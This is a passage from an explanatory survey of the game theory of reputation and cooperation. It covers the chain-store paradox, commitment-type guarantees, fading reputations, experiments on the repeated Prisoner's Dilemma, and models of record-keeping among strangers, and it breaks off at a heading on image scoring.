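Reputation can sustain threats in the same way. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, a chain faces possible rivals one after another. If a rival stays out, the chain earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the rival earns nothing. If the rival enters, the chain can fight, in which case each loses 1, or give way, in which case the chain gets 0 and the rival gets *b*.

The chain will give way to the last rival because it has nobody left to deter. By backward induction, it never fights, so every rival enters. Selten called this a paradox. Wolitzky asks what the 101st of a thousand rivals should do after the chain has fought the first hundred, each time contrary to the theory's prediction.

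Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the paradox in 1982 by allowing a small chance μ that the chain always fights. A rival stays out if the chance of a fight is above π = *b*/(1+*b*), which is one half when *b* is 1. An ordinary chain gives way to the last rival, who therefore stays out only if μ is above π. With two rivals left, an ordinary chain whose reputation is below π fights just often enough that a fight would raise its reputation to π. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then μ/π, which is above π if μ is above π². The threshold is multiplied by π for each earlier rival, so when *k* rivals are left, the next one stays out if μ is above πᵏ.

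With μ = 0.01 and π = 0.5, μ is above π⁷ but below π⁶, so the first fourteen of twenty rivals stay out. The chain never has to fight them, and its reputation stays at 1 per cent throughout. They stay out because they know that even an ordinary chain would probably fight to protect its reputation. This is good for the chain and bad for the rivals, who would each have earned *b*.

### A guarantee for a patient player

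Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a way to depend less on the modeller's choice of type. They asked how much a patient player could be sure of earning just by always behaving well, rather than trying to work out what happens in equilibrium.

Mailath and Samuelson's product-choice game illustrates the argument. A long-lived firm meets a new customer in each round. The firm chooses its effort while the customer chooses between a custom product, which is worth having only if the firm works hard, and a standard one. The firm's payoff is listed first and is half that in Mailath and Samuelson's version, to keep the numbers simple.

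| | Customer buys custom | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm more in the current round. A customer buys custom if she thinks high effort is more than 50 per cent likely, so π is 0.5. The firm's Stackelberg payoff, which comes from high effort, is 1 per round. If the firm is patient enough and everyone knows it is ordinary, repeated play has an equilibrium for every average payoff to the firm from 0.5 to 1.

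Now suppose customers give a chance μ to a type that always makes a high effort, and that they can see everything the firm has done. Let the firm make a high effort in every round. If a customer expected high effort with probability *p*, then after seeing it, later customers raise the probability of the committed type from μ to μ/*p*. In a round that goes badly for the firm, *p* was at most π, so the probability grows by a factor of at least 1/π. It never falls, because the firm never slips, and it can't exceed 1. So after *K* bad rounds μ/πᴷ is at most 1, which means that

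*K* ≤ ln μ / ln π.

For μ = 0.01 and π = 0.5 this is 6.6, so at most six rounds can go badly. Each bad round at least doubles the probability that the firm is the committed type, from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64. At 64 per cent a customer must expect high effort, whatever she thinks an ordinary firm would do. In the worst case the bad rounds all come first and the firm earns nothing in them. Its average payoff, weighting each round by δ as before, is then δ⁶, which is about 0.74 at δ = 0.95 and 0.94 at δ = 0.99. The firm's payoff in any equilibrium must be at least this high, because it could always choose to behave this way.

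| Prior μ | Confidence customers need, π | Most bad rounds | Guarantee at δ = 0.95 | Guarantee at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 50% | 6 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001% | 50% | 19 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 90% | 43 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Making the committed type ten thousand times rarer, from 1 per cent to one in a million, adds only thirteen bad rounds. Demanding customers are a bigger problem, because someone who wants to be 90 per cent sure of good conduct may already think it likely, and so learn little from seeing it. The guarantee is no weaker if customers also believe in any number of other odd types.

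The guarantee is for the firm. It doesn't mean that the firm will make a high effort, since another action may be even better for it. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, points out that in some equilibria of the standard model, the patient player rarely takes the good action and customers get no more than they could secure on their own.

### What the guarantee requires

The argument works only if one player is patient and expects to play for a long time. With μ = 0.01 and π = 0.5, the guarantee exceeds the 0.5 the firm could get from constant low effort only if δ is above 0.89. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) singles out this patience as crucial to the original result. The opponents must be short-lived, so that each does what is best for herself today, and they must see what the patient player did.

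Even with all this in place, the guarantee doesn't help Bob in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A short-lived partner does best to defect however honest she thinks he is. As Mailath and Samuelson note, the best fixed action for him to be known for is therefore defection, which guarantees him a payoff of 0. A good reputation helps when others respond to it with trust, as customers do in the product-choice game. In the game of Kreps and colleagues, Alice had a reason to cooperate only because both players stayed to the end and tit-for-tat would have punished her for defecting.

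It also matters who moves first. In Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, the customer decides whether to buy before the firm chooses its effort. If she doesn't buy, nobody finds out what the firm would have done. In one equilibrium, no one ever buys and the firm earns nothing, even though customers think it might be the committed type. The trust game has the same structure, so a trustee may never get the chance to show that he is honest. The chain store avoids this problem because it wants rivals to stay out. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) adds that in sequential-move games, the standard results do not establish the most a patient player can earn, or whether uncertainty about types helps at all.

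### Reputations that fade

Customers often see only results, which depend partly on luck, and have to guess at effort. Suppose a good result follows high effort two times in three and low effort one time in three. Mailath and Samuelson measure what a customer learns from a round by how badly she predicted its result. By this measure, a bad round carries about a twelfth as much information as it does when effort is visible. With μ = 0.01, about 81 rounds can go badly on average, compared with six when effort is visible. At δ = 0.99, the firm's guarantee falls to 0.19, less than it can get from low effort. Raising δ to 0.999 brings the guarantee back to 0.92.

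However, the firm may gain more from a reputation when results are noisy, compared with having none. If customers know the firm is ordinary and can see one another's purchases, the repeated game with these same odds has only one equilibrium outcome, low effort in every round. A small doubt among customers about the firm's type rules out that outcome if the firm is patient enough.

But the reputation won't last. In 2004 Martin Cripps, together with Mailath and Samuelson, proved that if results are noisy and the firm is in fact ordinary, customers eventually become almost certain that it is. When customers are nearly sure of high effort, they blame a bad result on luck, so the firm sometimes makes less effort because doing so barely hurts its reputation. These lapses make bad results slightly more common than they would be for a committed firm, and customers who see enough results notice the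 difference.

The fading is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee values the whole relationship from its first day and gives almost no weight to the distant future. The guarantee matters more to a new firm deciding whether to invest in its name, while the fading matters more to someone studying a long-established relationship or worrying about customers who come late.

Long-run reputations can survive if customers never become certain what kind of firm they are dealing with. Wolitzky describes work by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson in which the player's type occasionally changes unseen. Even a small chance of this restores a guarantee at every later date. Mailath and Samuelson give a related model in which an incompetent owner may have taken over the firm. Customers' doubt about this can help the firm, because without it they become so sure the firm is competent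 that a bad result barely changes their minds, and the firm stops trying.

### When wanting to look good destroys trade

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki (2003) found a case in which the wish for a good reputation leaves everyone worse off. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, a patient is equally likely to need aspirin or a heart transplant, and only the doctor can tell which. The patient and an ordinary doctor each gain *u* if the treatment is right and lose a larger amount, *w*, if it is wrong, so in a single visit an ordinary doctor would give the right treatment. But there is a small chance that the doctor is a bad type who always recommends a transplant. Later patients see which treatments the doctor gave, but not whether they were needed.

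Suppose *u* = 1, *w* = 2 and the chance that the doctor is bad is 1 per cent. If honest doctors always give the right treatment, patients should go to the doctor as long as the probability that she is bad is below two thirds. Each transplant doubles the odds that she is bad, because a bad doctor always recommends one and an honest doctor does so half the time. So if an honest doctor's first eight patients all need transplants and she recommends them, her career will end. After seven transplants, an honest doctor who cares enough about future business will prescribe aspirin to an eighth patient who needs a transplant, because this proves she isn't bad and keeps her in business.

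Patients can predict that after seven transplants the doctor will prescribe aspirin to everyone, because an eighth transplant would end her career. She would then be no use to them, so they stop coming after the seventh. That means the seventh transplant now ends her career, and she has the same reason to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier transplant, back to the first, and if the doctor cares enough about future business, nobody ever consults her. The conduct that protects her reputation is bad for her patients, whereas a firm that works harder to protect its reputation at least serves its current customer well.

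### When the audience is patient too

A short-lived customer who expects high effort today just responds to it, but a long-lived partner also has to think about what her response will lead to later. Mailath and Samuelson give an example adapted from Klaus Schmidt. Alice is sure that Bob will take the action he wants to be known for. Her best response would earn each of them 10, while another response would earn her 9 and cost him 7.

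In one equilibrium, she alternates between the two and averages 9.5, because she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob would punish her permanently if she broke the pattern. Breaking it would give her 10 with probability 0.9 and at most 1 otherwise, an average of no more than 9.1. So she keeps to it, and Bob averages 1.5 when he might have had 10. He can't reassure her by behaving well while she keeps to the pattern, because that gives her no evidence of what he would do if she broke it. This can happen even if he is far more patient than she is.

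Reputation can fail between two equally patient players even when they want the same thing. Cripps and Jonathan Thomas (1997) studied a game in which both players get 1 if both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise, and each may be committed to that action. When the players are very patient and the chance of commitment is small, both can earn close to nothing in equilibrium. As Wolitzky explains it, the number of times one player is willing to take the action to convince the other grows in proportion to how convinced the other must be before responding.

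When each player wants a reputation that benefits only themselves, they may try to outlast each other. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) analyses a player who bargains with two others at once, in public. Each round without a concession is evidence that a player is the type that never concedes, and by a certain date the others are sure that anyone still holding out is that type. If the central player concedes in one dispute while both are open, she reveals that she is an ordinary bargainer, and both disputes end immediately. So she can't accommodate one opponent while keeping a reputation for toughness with the other.

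### Short and coarse records

The original argument assumes that customers see the seller's full history, which few real customers do. Pei cites eBay, which showed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the last six months, but not their order. In his model, each customer sees only how often the seller took each action in the last *K* rounds, and doesn't know how long the game has lasted. He proves that a patient seller can still secure the full commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if *K* is 1.

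This is surprising, because one good action is weak evidence. The proof assumes that high effort costs the seller less when customers trust him. If he finds it worthwhile to rebuild a spoiled record when customers are wary, he can't also find it worthwhile to spoil a clean one when they trust him. He therefore exploits a clean record at most once in the game, so a customer who sees a clean record has little reason to fear that he will exploit it now.

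The result changes if cheating is more profitable the more customers trust the seller. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, sellers then behave honestly until their visible record is clean, cheat, and start again. In the simple version that Mailath and Samuelson present, customers see only the seller's last action. An ordinary seller cheats if that action was good and otherwise tosses a coin to decide. Customers tolerate this because at least half the sellers are honest and the record is too short to tell them from the ordinary ones.

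Pei also finds that a longer record can make customers worse off. More customers learn of each lapse, but it is weaker evidence that the seller will cheat again. Suppose customers think an ordinary seller cheats once every ten rounds, and the record covers ten rounds. A customer who sees one lapse knows that the seller isn't the committed type, but she thinks the chance of being cheated today is only about one in ten, so she buys anyway. The seller then has no reason to stop cheating. If the record is shorter than a certain cutoff, this can't happen, and in every equilibrium the seller makes a high effort almost all the time.

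A record can be as small as a single bit of information. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) considers people who have one dealing when young and one when old, with a one-bit record of the first that only the second partner sees. The record has value only once, and the paper works out which types of people this setup selects.

### Experiments

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the theory in 1988 with an eight-round lending game in which a borrower faced a series of lenders. A lender earned 10 by not lending, earned 40 if the borrower repaid, and lost 100 if he defaulted. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting. There was a one-in-three chance that the experimenters gave the borrower different payoffs that made repaying better for him.

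The reasoning of the chain-store game applies here. A lender should lend if repayment is more than 79 per cent likely, and ln(1/3)/ln(0.79) is about 4.6, so lenders should always lend in the first four rounds and become selective in the last four. Subjects roughly followed this pattern once they had experience, but ordinary borrowers repaid more often than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by supposing that subjects arrived believing there was about a 17 per cent chance that a borrower with ordinary payoffs would repay anyway.

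Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the four-author result by separately varying whether subjects could build a reputation and what they believed about their partners. Subjects played 200 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with *g* = 1.67 and *l* = 1.33. Some kept the same partner for ten rounds at a time, while others changed partners every round and so could not build a reputation. In two further conditions, subjects played ten-round games knowing that their partner might be a computer program playing tit-for-tat. The chance of this was 50 per cent in one condition and 0.1 per cent in the other.

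Subjects with a fixed partner cooperated more than those whose partners kept changing, and a 50% chance of playing the computer program kept cooperation going longer. Andreoni and Miller conclude that the reputation model predicts behaviour well. The comparison between the two computer conditions is more telling, because they differed only in what subjects believed about their partner.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017; final version 2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one that combined two sets of payoffs with games of four and eight rounds. The last column shows how confident a player must be in the partner for grim trigger to be a better choice than always defecting. For a game of *N* rounds, this threshold is *l*/(*N*−1−*g*+*l*).

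| Payoffs | Rounds | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1, *l* = 1.42 | 8 | 19% |
| *g* = 1, *l* = 1.42 | 4 | 41% |
| *g* = 3, *l* = 2.83 | 8 | 41% |
| *g* = 3, *l* = 2.83 | 4 | 100% |

The payoffs and the number of rounds had a significant effect on how much people cooperated at first, although by backward induction neither should matter. An important part of this effect was explained by how confident a player needed to be that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. With experience, subjects settled on cooperating up to a certain round and then defecting, which looks much like the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. But as they played more games, they began defecting in earlier rounds.

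That drift would not occur if the share of tit-for-tat players were fixed and subjects knew what it was. Subjects may have been discovering that fewer of their partners were committed cooperators than they had thought, or learning backward induction one step at a time, and it is hard to tell which from their choices alone. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel also asked subjects what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, and subjects correctly expected play to develop differently in games with a known end and games without one. Subjects differed a good deal in which strategies they thought their partners were using, so the same opening move could reassure one player and leave another unconvinced.

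## Strangers who see part of a partner's past

If Bob will never meet Alice again and nobody hears how he treated her, he has no relationship or record to protect. In a small community, his conduct can still affect how others later treat him, because the people he cheats go on to deal with others. Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 showed that this effect alone can sustain cooperation among players who know nothing about their partners, including their identities.

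### Contagious punishment

In these equilibria, everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. This is a grim trigger strategy, except that players punish whoever they meet next instead of the culprit. After Bob cheats Alice, she defects against her next partner, who then defects against someone else, and so on until Bob has few cooperators left to cheat.

Suppose four players pair off at random in each round, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1. Bob defects against Alice and earns 1.5. In the next round he has a one-in-three chance of meeting Alice again, in which case both defect and nothing else changes. Otherwise he and Alice each meet one of the other two players, Bob earns another 1.5, and after that everyone defects. His total averages (1+*g*)(3+δ)/(3−δ), compared with 1/(1−δ) if he always cooperates. Defecting therefore earns him less if δ is above about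 0.54, whereas the threshold with a fixed partner was one third.

Larger groups need more patience, but the patience required grows slowly with group size. While defectors are few, their number roughly doubles each round, so defection takes about 13 rounds to reach all of a thousand people and about 24 to reach a million. With the same payoffs, a group of a thousand needs a δ of about 0.89. In general, as Wolitzky explains, the strategy works if (1−δ) log *N* is close to zero, where *N* is the number of players.

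Someone who has just met a defector must also be willing to start defecting, but a very patient player might prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread of defection. Ellison dealt with this by making the punishment milder, for example by letting a public random signal occasionally restart cooperation. If the punishment is just severe enough to deter the first defection, a player who knows that others are already defecting has less to lose and so prefers to defect too.

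Contagion works in a Prisoner's Dilemma partly because defection is the best action whatever the partner does. In the product-choice game, however, a customer who gets shoddy work in the first round should still expect good work from the next firm she meets, so she has no reason to stop buying. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz extended contagion to such games, but their strategies are much more complicated.

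### One stubborn defector

Ellison's version can survive occasional mistakes if they are rare enough for the size of the group. As he pointed out, it can't survive a single player who defects in every round. In a group of a thousand, one such player would lead everyone to defect after about 13 rounds, and again soon after every restart. Anyone who thinks the group contains such a player should expect general defection even after a long run of partners who cooperate, and has no reason to cooperate in the meantime.

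Wolitzky describes a more general result that he and Takuo Sugaya proved in 2020. Each player has a small independent chance of being a commitment type that always defects. With 10,000 players and a 1 per cent chance, there are about 100 of these types, give or take ten. If Alice starts defecting in every round, the others face the same population as if there were one more committed defector, which hardly changes how they behave in a group that size. She gains *g* or *l* each time she would otherwise have cooperated and loses almost nothing. So in any equilibrium she must already be defecting nearly all the time. This holds for every δ once the population is large enough.

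Knowing who one's partners are helps only if the same people meet often. Two players who expect to meet again soon can use grim trigger with each other and ignore everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation collapses again if the group is so large that any two players seldom meet. Each player learns only one other person's action per round, which is too slow to keep track of everybody before punishment becomes too distant to matter. Cooperation becomes possible if partners can gossip about the whole group before each deal.

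Experiments also provide little evidence that people in larger groups behave as contagion predicts. John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009) compared fixed pairs with strangers who changed partners every round. Cooperation grew with experience in the fixed pairs, but no cooperative norm emerged among the strangers. Heller and Mohlin cite this as evidence that people don't play contagious equilibria, and suggest that this is because those equilibria are fragile. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari (2009) did find that anonymous strangers could sustain cooperation, but in groups of only four, where defection would reach everyone within a few rounds. Their subjects mostly favoured strategies that punished selectively, rather than punishing whoever they met next, as contagion does.

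### A small sample of past actions

In Heller and Mohlin's model, an infinite population pairs off at random, round after round, with no known beginning. Before each deal, each player privately sees *k* actions drawn at random from the partner's whole past, and responds only to the number of defections among them. Almost everyone is an ordinary player who wants the highest long-run average payoff. A tiny share are commitment types, at least some of whom sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, whatever they see. Heller and Mohlin look for equilibria that survive as this share shrinks towards zero.

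Later partners see that Alice defected but not whom she defected against, so every defection harms her reputation equally. But her immediate gain from defecting is *g* if her partner cooperates and *l* if he defects.

Suppose *g* is greater than *l*, as in a game with *g* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.4. Alice then gains most by cheating the people most likely to cooperate. If she is going to cooperate some of the time, she does better to cooperate with partners who will probably defect, since she gives up less by doing so. Because of the commitment types, a partner with more visible defections is more likely to defect. Ordinary players therefore treat partners with bad records at least as well as those with good ones. A player who always defects is treated no worse than anyone else and gains in every deal, so cooperation breaks down. This happens however large *k*, the number of past actions players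 see, is.

If *g* is less than *l*, as in a game with *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7, the incentives point the right way. Alice gains more by defecting against a likely defector than against a likely cooperator, and the cost to her reputation is the same. If players see at least two past actions, cooperation can survive, and under Heller and Mohlin's assumptions there is essentially one way to sustain it:

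- After seeing no defections, cooperate.
- After seeing two or more, defect.
- After seeing exactly one, defect with some probability *q* that is above zero but below 1/*k*. (Equivalently, a share *q* of players always defect in this case and the rest never do.)

The response to one defection is mixed because neither simpler rule would work. If everyone overlooked a single defection, Bob could defect once in a hundred deals. A partner who samples two of his actions would see two defections only once in ten thousand deals, so Bob would gain regularly and almost never be punished. If everyone punished a single defection, each one would appear in *k* later samples on average and provoke *k* more. With *k* at two or above, defections would multiply until cooperation collapsed.

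The value of *q* makes a player who sees one defection exactly indifferent between her two actions. Let *x* be the chance that a partner with one visible defection will defect now. Then

*kq*(1+*l*) = *xl* + (1−*x*)*g*.

The right-hand side is what Alice gains by defecting. The left-hand side is what she loses later. On average, *k* partners see this defection, a share *q* of them defect in response, and each of those leaves her with −*l* instead of 1. In Heller and Mohlin's example, *g* = 1, *l* = 3, *k* = 2, and the commitment types toss a coin. One in three partners with a single visible defection is a coin-tosser, so *x* is a sixth, and *q* is also a sixth.

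With *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7, *kq* is about 0.6 for any *x*. Each defection provokes 0.6 more on average, those provoke another 0.36, and the chain of defections dies out.

If players see only one past action, cooperation also requires *g* to be less than 1. Partners punish a single observed defection only some of the time, so someone who always defects still earns 1+*g* from those who don't punish him. When *k* is two or more, every partner sees at least two defections and he earns nothing. In the game with *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7, a second observation therefore takes players from no cooperation to full cooperation.

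Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium in all these cases. The negative result for *g* greater than *l* is weaker if players can respond to the date, the order of events or their own past conduct. Heller and Mohlin then rule out only full cooperation, and they conjecture that partial cooperation might still be possible. In this version of the model, if *g* is at most *l* and *k* is at least two, full cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is above *l*/(1+*l*), or about 0.63 for an *l* of 1.7.

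### Seeing both sides of a deal

When *g* exceeded *l*, the difficulty was that Alice faced the same consequences for cheating an honest partner as for defending herself against a cheat. Future partners can tell the two apart if they also know what the other party did.

Even a vague complaint can give Alice a reason to defect against likely cheats and cooperate with everyone else, including when *g* is greater than *l*. Suppose she learns only whether both sides cooperated in each sampled deal. If they didn't, she can't tell who was at fault, as when a buyer and a seller blame each other. A deal with a defector leaves a conflict on Alice's own record whatever she does, so defecting in that deal does no further damage to her record.

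Unfortunately the victim's record suffers too. To deter Alice from cheating a cooperator, *kq* must be at least *g*/(1+*l*). Since each one-sided defection leaves a conflict on two people's records, it provokes at least 2*g*/(1+*l*) further defections. These die out only if that number is below 1, which means

*g* < (1+*l*)/2.

Heller and Mohlin call games that meet this condition "mild" and games with a larger *g* "acute". In the game with *g* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.4, each defection leads to about 0.86 further defections, so cooperation can recover. In the game with *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7, each defection leads to about 1.19 more, so defection spreads.

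The same threshold applies even if players see the full action profile, meaning what both sides did in each sampled deal, but for a different reason. Suppose Alice sees that Bob once defected against a cooperator. He may be a commitment type, or he may be an ordinary player who was punishing someone for a visible defection. In a simplified case where commitment types seldom defect against partners with clean records, the probability that he is ordinary is *kq*, which is at least 43 per cent in the mild game above and at least 59 per cent in the acute one.

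In the acute game, then, most people whose records show a one-sided defection were punishing someone. A mutual defection probably involved a commitment type, so it is the worse sign. Alice's best response is to defect against anyone she has seen in a mutual defection. People then lose a lot by defending themselves against cheats, and the incentives that supported cooperation disappear.

The table compares the two games when players sample at least two past deals.

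| What players see of each sampled deal | Cooperation is possible if | *g* = 0.6, *l* = 0.4 | *g* = 1.6, *l* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's action | *g* < *l* | No | Yes |
| Whether both cooperated | *g* < (1+*l*)/2 | Yes | No |
| Both actions | *g* < (1+*l*)/2 | Yes | No |
| The partner's action, if the other party cooperated | Always | Yes | Yes |

In the game with *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7, players who see both actions can't sustain cooperation, even though they know more than players who see only the partner's action. Any one player could ignore the extra information, but if everyone else uses it to judge her, that changes what she should do.

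In the last row, Alice sees what Bob did in a past deal only if the other party cooperated. If the other party defected, she learns that but, by design, not what Bob did. Defecting against a defector therefore gains a player *l* now with no later penalty, while defecting against a cooperator damages the player's record. This gives players a reason to punish likely defectors and cooperate with everyone else for any values of *g* and *l*, so cooperation is possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

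Some of these "yes" entries are more secure than others. When players see only actions, or only whether there was a conflict, cooperation in the games marked "yes" survives whatever the commitment types do. When players see full profiles, or everything except conduct towards defectors, cooperation fails if the commitment types defect nearly all the time. Ordinary players then always recognise the commitment types and defect against them, so observers learn little from a one-sided defection about whether either party is a cheat. For a mild game in which *g* exceeds *l*, a record of conflicts alone is therefore more dependable than full profiles.

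### Complete records

Players have much more information in Satoru Takahashi's 2010 model. Each sees all the partner's past actions, though still not what others did to the partner. If *g* is less than *l*, players can apply grim trigger to records, cooperating when both have clean records and defecting otherwise. A player who defects, even with justification, then permanently loses her clean record and with it δ/(1−δ), the value of all later cooperation.

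The loss from a spoiled record must be greater than *g*, or she would cheat honest partners. It must also be less than *l*, or she would let a known cheat exploit her rather than spoil her record by punishing him. With *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7, δ must lie between about 0.615 and 0.630. More patient players would lose too much from a spoiled record to be willing to punish.

Takahashi avoids this problem with a technique of Ellison's called threading, which splits the rounds into several separate games played in rotation. At δ = 0.99, for instance, players could run 47 such games, each with its own records. Each game is then played only every 47th round, so its effective δ is 0.99⁴⁷, or about 0.62. This is neat mathematically, but it is hard to imagine traders doing it. Wolitzky adds that if the records contain errors, play in this equilibrium eventually deteriorates into mutual defection.

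Takahashi's construction can also support cooperation when *g* is greater than *l*, but only by making players indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. Alice's chance of cooperating depends on Bob's record and not on her own, so Bob can't use her record to predict what she will do. Since he is indifferent, he is willing to reward good records and punish bad ones. Heller and Mohlin show that a few commitment types break this indifference. Bob can now infer something from Alice's record about how she is likely to act, and because his gain from defecting depends on her action, he can't be indifferent between cooperating and defecting with every partner.

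Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, looked for cooperation that doesn't depend on such delicate indifference. In their model a record again reflects only a player's own past behaviour. They find that "tolerant" trigger strategies, which allow several recorded defections before treating a player as a defector, can robustly sustain some cooperation when a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. In the opposite case, they find that no strategy can robustly sustain cooperation.

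Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky give exact conditions in a longer paper, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021). In their model, players leave the population at random and newcomers replace them. Both partners can see both records, which contain occasional errors. The equilibria must be strict, meaning that each player strictly prefers the prescribed action. There must also be no other equilibrium of a single encounter that would make both partners better off. They then examine what happens as players live longer and errors become rarer.

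If *g* is at least *l*, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to defect. If *g* is less than *l*, nearly full cooperation is possible when either *g* < 1 or *l* > *g* + *g*², and otherwise no cooperation is possible. As *g* passes 1, the loss *l* needed for cooperation jumps from 1 to 2. The paper calls games with *g* < 1 "mild", a term Heller and Mohlin use for a different condition.

Tolerant strategies achieve less cooperation without threading. In a working paper that Clark and colleagues summarise, such strategies work only if *g* is below *l*/(1+*l*), and the share of cooperation then lies between *g* and *l*/(1+*l*). With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 3, the share is between 50 and 75 per cent.

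### Players who cooperate with anyone

The condition *l* > *g* + *g*² comes from players whom Clark and colleagues call "supercooperators". Their records require them to cooperate even with a known defector, whereas most players who cooperate in this model do so only with partners they expect to cooperate.

When *g* is 1 or more, their equilibrium works like a system of penalty points. Players begin as defectors. After a certain number of recorded defections they switch to cooperating with cooperators, and after a further number they reach their last chance, when one more recorded defection will make them permanent defectors, with whom most other players will not cooperate. A player on her last chance has so much to lose that she cooperates even with a defector, accepting −*l* to protect her record. A player further from the limit might leave the population before reaching it, so she has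 less to fear from another recorded defection and is willing to punish.

Supercooperators help sustain cooperation, even though defectors can exploit them. By avoiding further marks on their own records, supercooperators stay out of the defector group for longer. With fewer defectors, other cooperators punish less often, so they also keep good records for longer.

There is a limit to how many supercooperators the population can hold. If their share is *S*, a lifelong defector earns *S*(1+*g*) per round, and this must stay below 1 or newcomers would choose to defect for life. Let *P* be the share of players who cooperate only with cooperators. A clean record is worth protecting only if

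*P* + *S*(*l*−*g*) > *g*.

Without supercooperators, this requires *P* to exceed *g*, which is impossible if *g* is 1 or more. If *S* is at its maximum of 1/(1+*g*) and everyone else belongs to *P*, the left-hand side is *l*/(1+*g*), which exceeds *g* only if *l* > *g* + *g*². In the game with *g* = 1.6, *l* would have to be above 4.16, but it is only 1.7.

A record of only a player's own actions doesn't show whether a defection was punishment or cheating. Clark and colleagues find that cooperation is possible in every Prisoner's Dilemma if records also show what each partner did. In one construction, players lose their good standing if their record shows a one-sided defection, whether they or their partner defected, and regain it after enough mutual defections. Players in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.

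Alternatively, either partner could be free to refuse a deal, leaving both with a payoff between 0 and 1. Alice can then punish Bob by refusing to deal with him. She does better by cooperating with an honest partner than by refusing him, so needless refusals don't have to be deterred. Her record therefore only needs to show her own defections and can ignore her refusals. Many real traders can refuse deals, so the thresholds for the plain Prisoner's Dilemma may overstate how much information they need.

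### Where the models part

If players see only what a partner did, and *g* is greater than *l*, cooperation can't survive the robustness tests used in each of the three approaches. The approaches give different results for the game with *g* = 1.6 and *l* = 1.7.

| Model | What players see | *g* = 0.6, *l* = 0.4 | *g* = 1.6, *l* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi, strict equilibria | All the partner's actions | No | Yes |
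| Heller and Mohlin | A sample of the partner's actions | No | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues | A record of the partner's actions, with errors | No | No |
| Heller and Mohlin | A sample of both sides' actions | Yes | No |
| Clark and colleagues | A record of both sides' actions, with errors | Yes | Yes |

When players can see only their partner's past actions, researchers disagree about whether to allow errors and indifference. Takahashi's strict equilibrium depends on error-free records, and Clark and colleagues accept that such records can support cooperation in some games where the records in their own model can't. Heller and Mohlin allow errors, but their players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after seeing one defection. Clark and colleagues rule out this indifference by requiring strict equilibria.

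When both sides' actions are visible, the difference seems to come from whether Bob knows what Alice can see of his past. In Clark and colleagues' model, he does. If he has lost his good standing, he expects her to defect and defects himself, so punishment appears on the record as mutual defection and cheating as one-sided defection. In Heller and Mohlin's model, Bob doesn't know which of his past deals Alice has sampled, so he may cooperate while she punishes him, and her punishment then looks just like cheating. Shared records describe a platform where everyone can read everyone's ratings fairly well, while private sampling is closer to gossip.

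When *g* = *l*, the gain from defecting is the same whatever the partner does. This is true of the trade in caps and any other exchange where each side gives up a fixed amount to provide the other with a fixed benefit. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can be an equilibrium here, but only defection passes their stricter test of evolutionary stability, which requires that a small group who change strategy together do not prosper. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that defection is the only strict equilibrium when players see only each other's actions.

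People still cooperate often in this borderline case. Heller and Mohlin review experiments in which subjects saw three to six of a partner's past actions and typically cooperated 50 to 75 per cent of the time. They know of only one experiment with unequal *g* and *l*, by Binglin Gong and Chun-Lei Yang, which used *g* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.4. Subjects saw ten past actions, along with what the partner had known about others at the time, and their cooperation rate was 30 to 50 per cent.

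Heller and Mohlin regard the lower rate as consistent with their theory. This is weak support because the experiments differed in other ways and even 30 per cent is well above what the theory predicts for ordinary players. Subjects also defected more often when they saw more past defections, but many other strategies would produce this pattern.

Changing *l* alone would be a sharper test. People cooperate less with a fixed partner when *l* is larger. But Heller and Mohlin predict that a larger *l* makes cooperation easier among strangers who see each other's past actions, because it gives them more reason to defect against those with bad records. As of 2017, they knew of no experiment that showed subjects either past conflicts or the full action profiles.

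## Rules for judging someone else's conduct

People who ask about Bob usually hear only whether he is all right, rather than a list of his past deals. Someone has to turn his actions into that label, and the rule they use affects which conduct benefits him.

Researchers mostly study these rules in the donation game. Two people meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or can do nothing. The recipient makes no choice. If two players each act as donor to the other, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma where *g* and *l* both equal *c*/(*b*−*c*), the same borderline case as the trade in caps.

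### Image scoring

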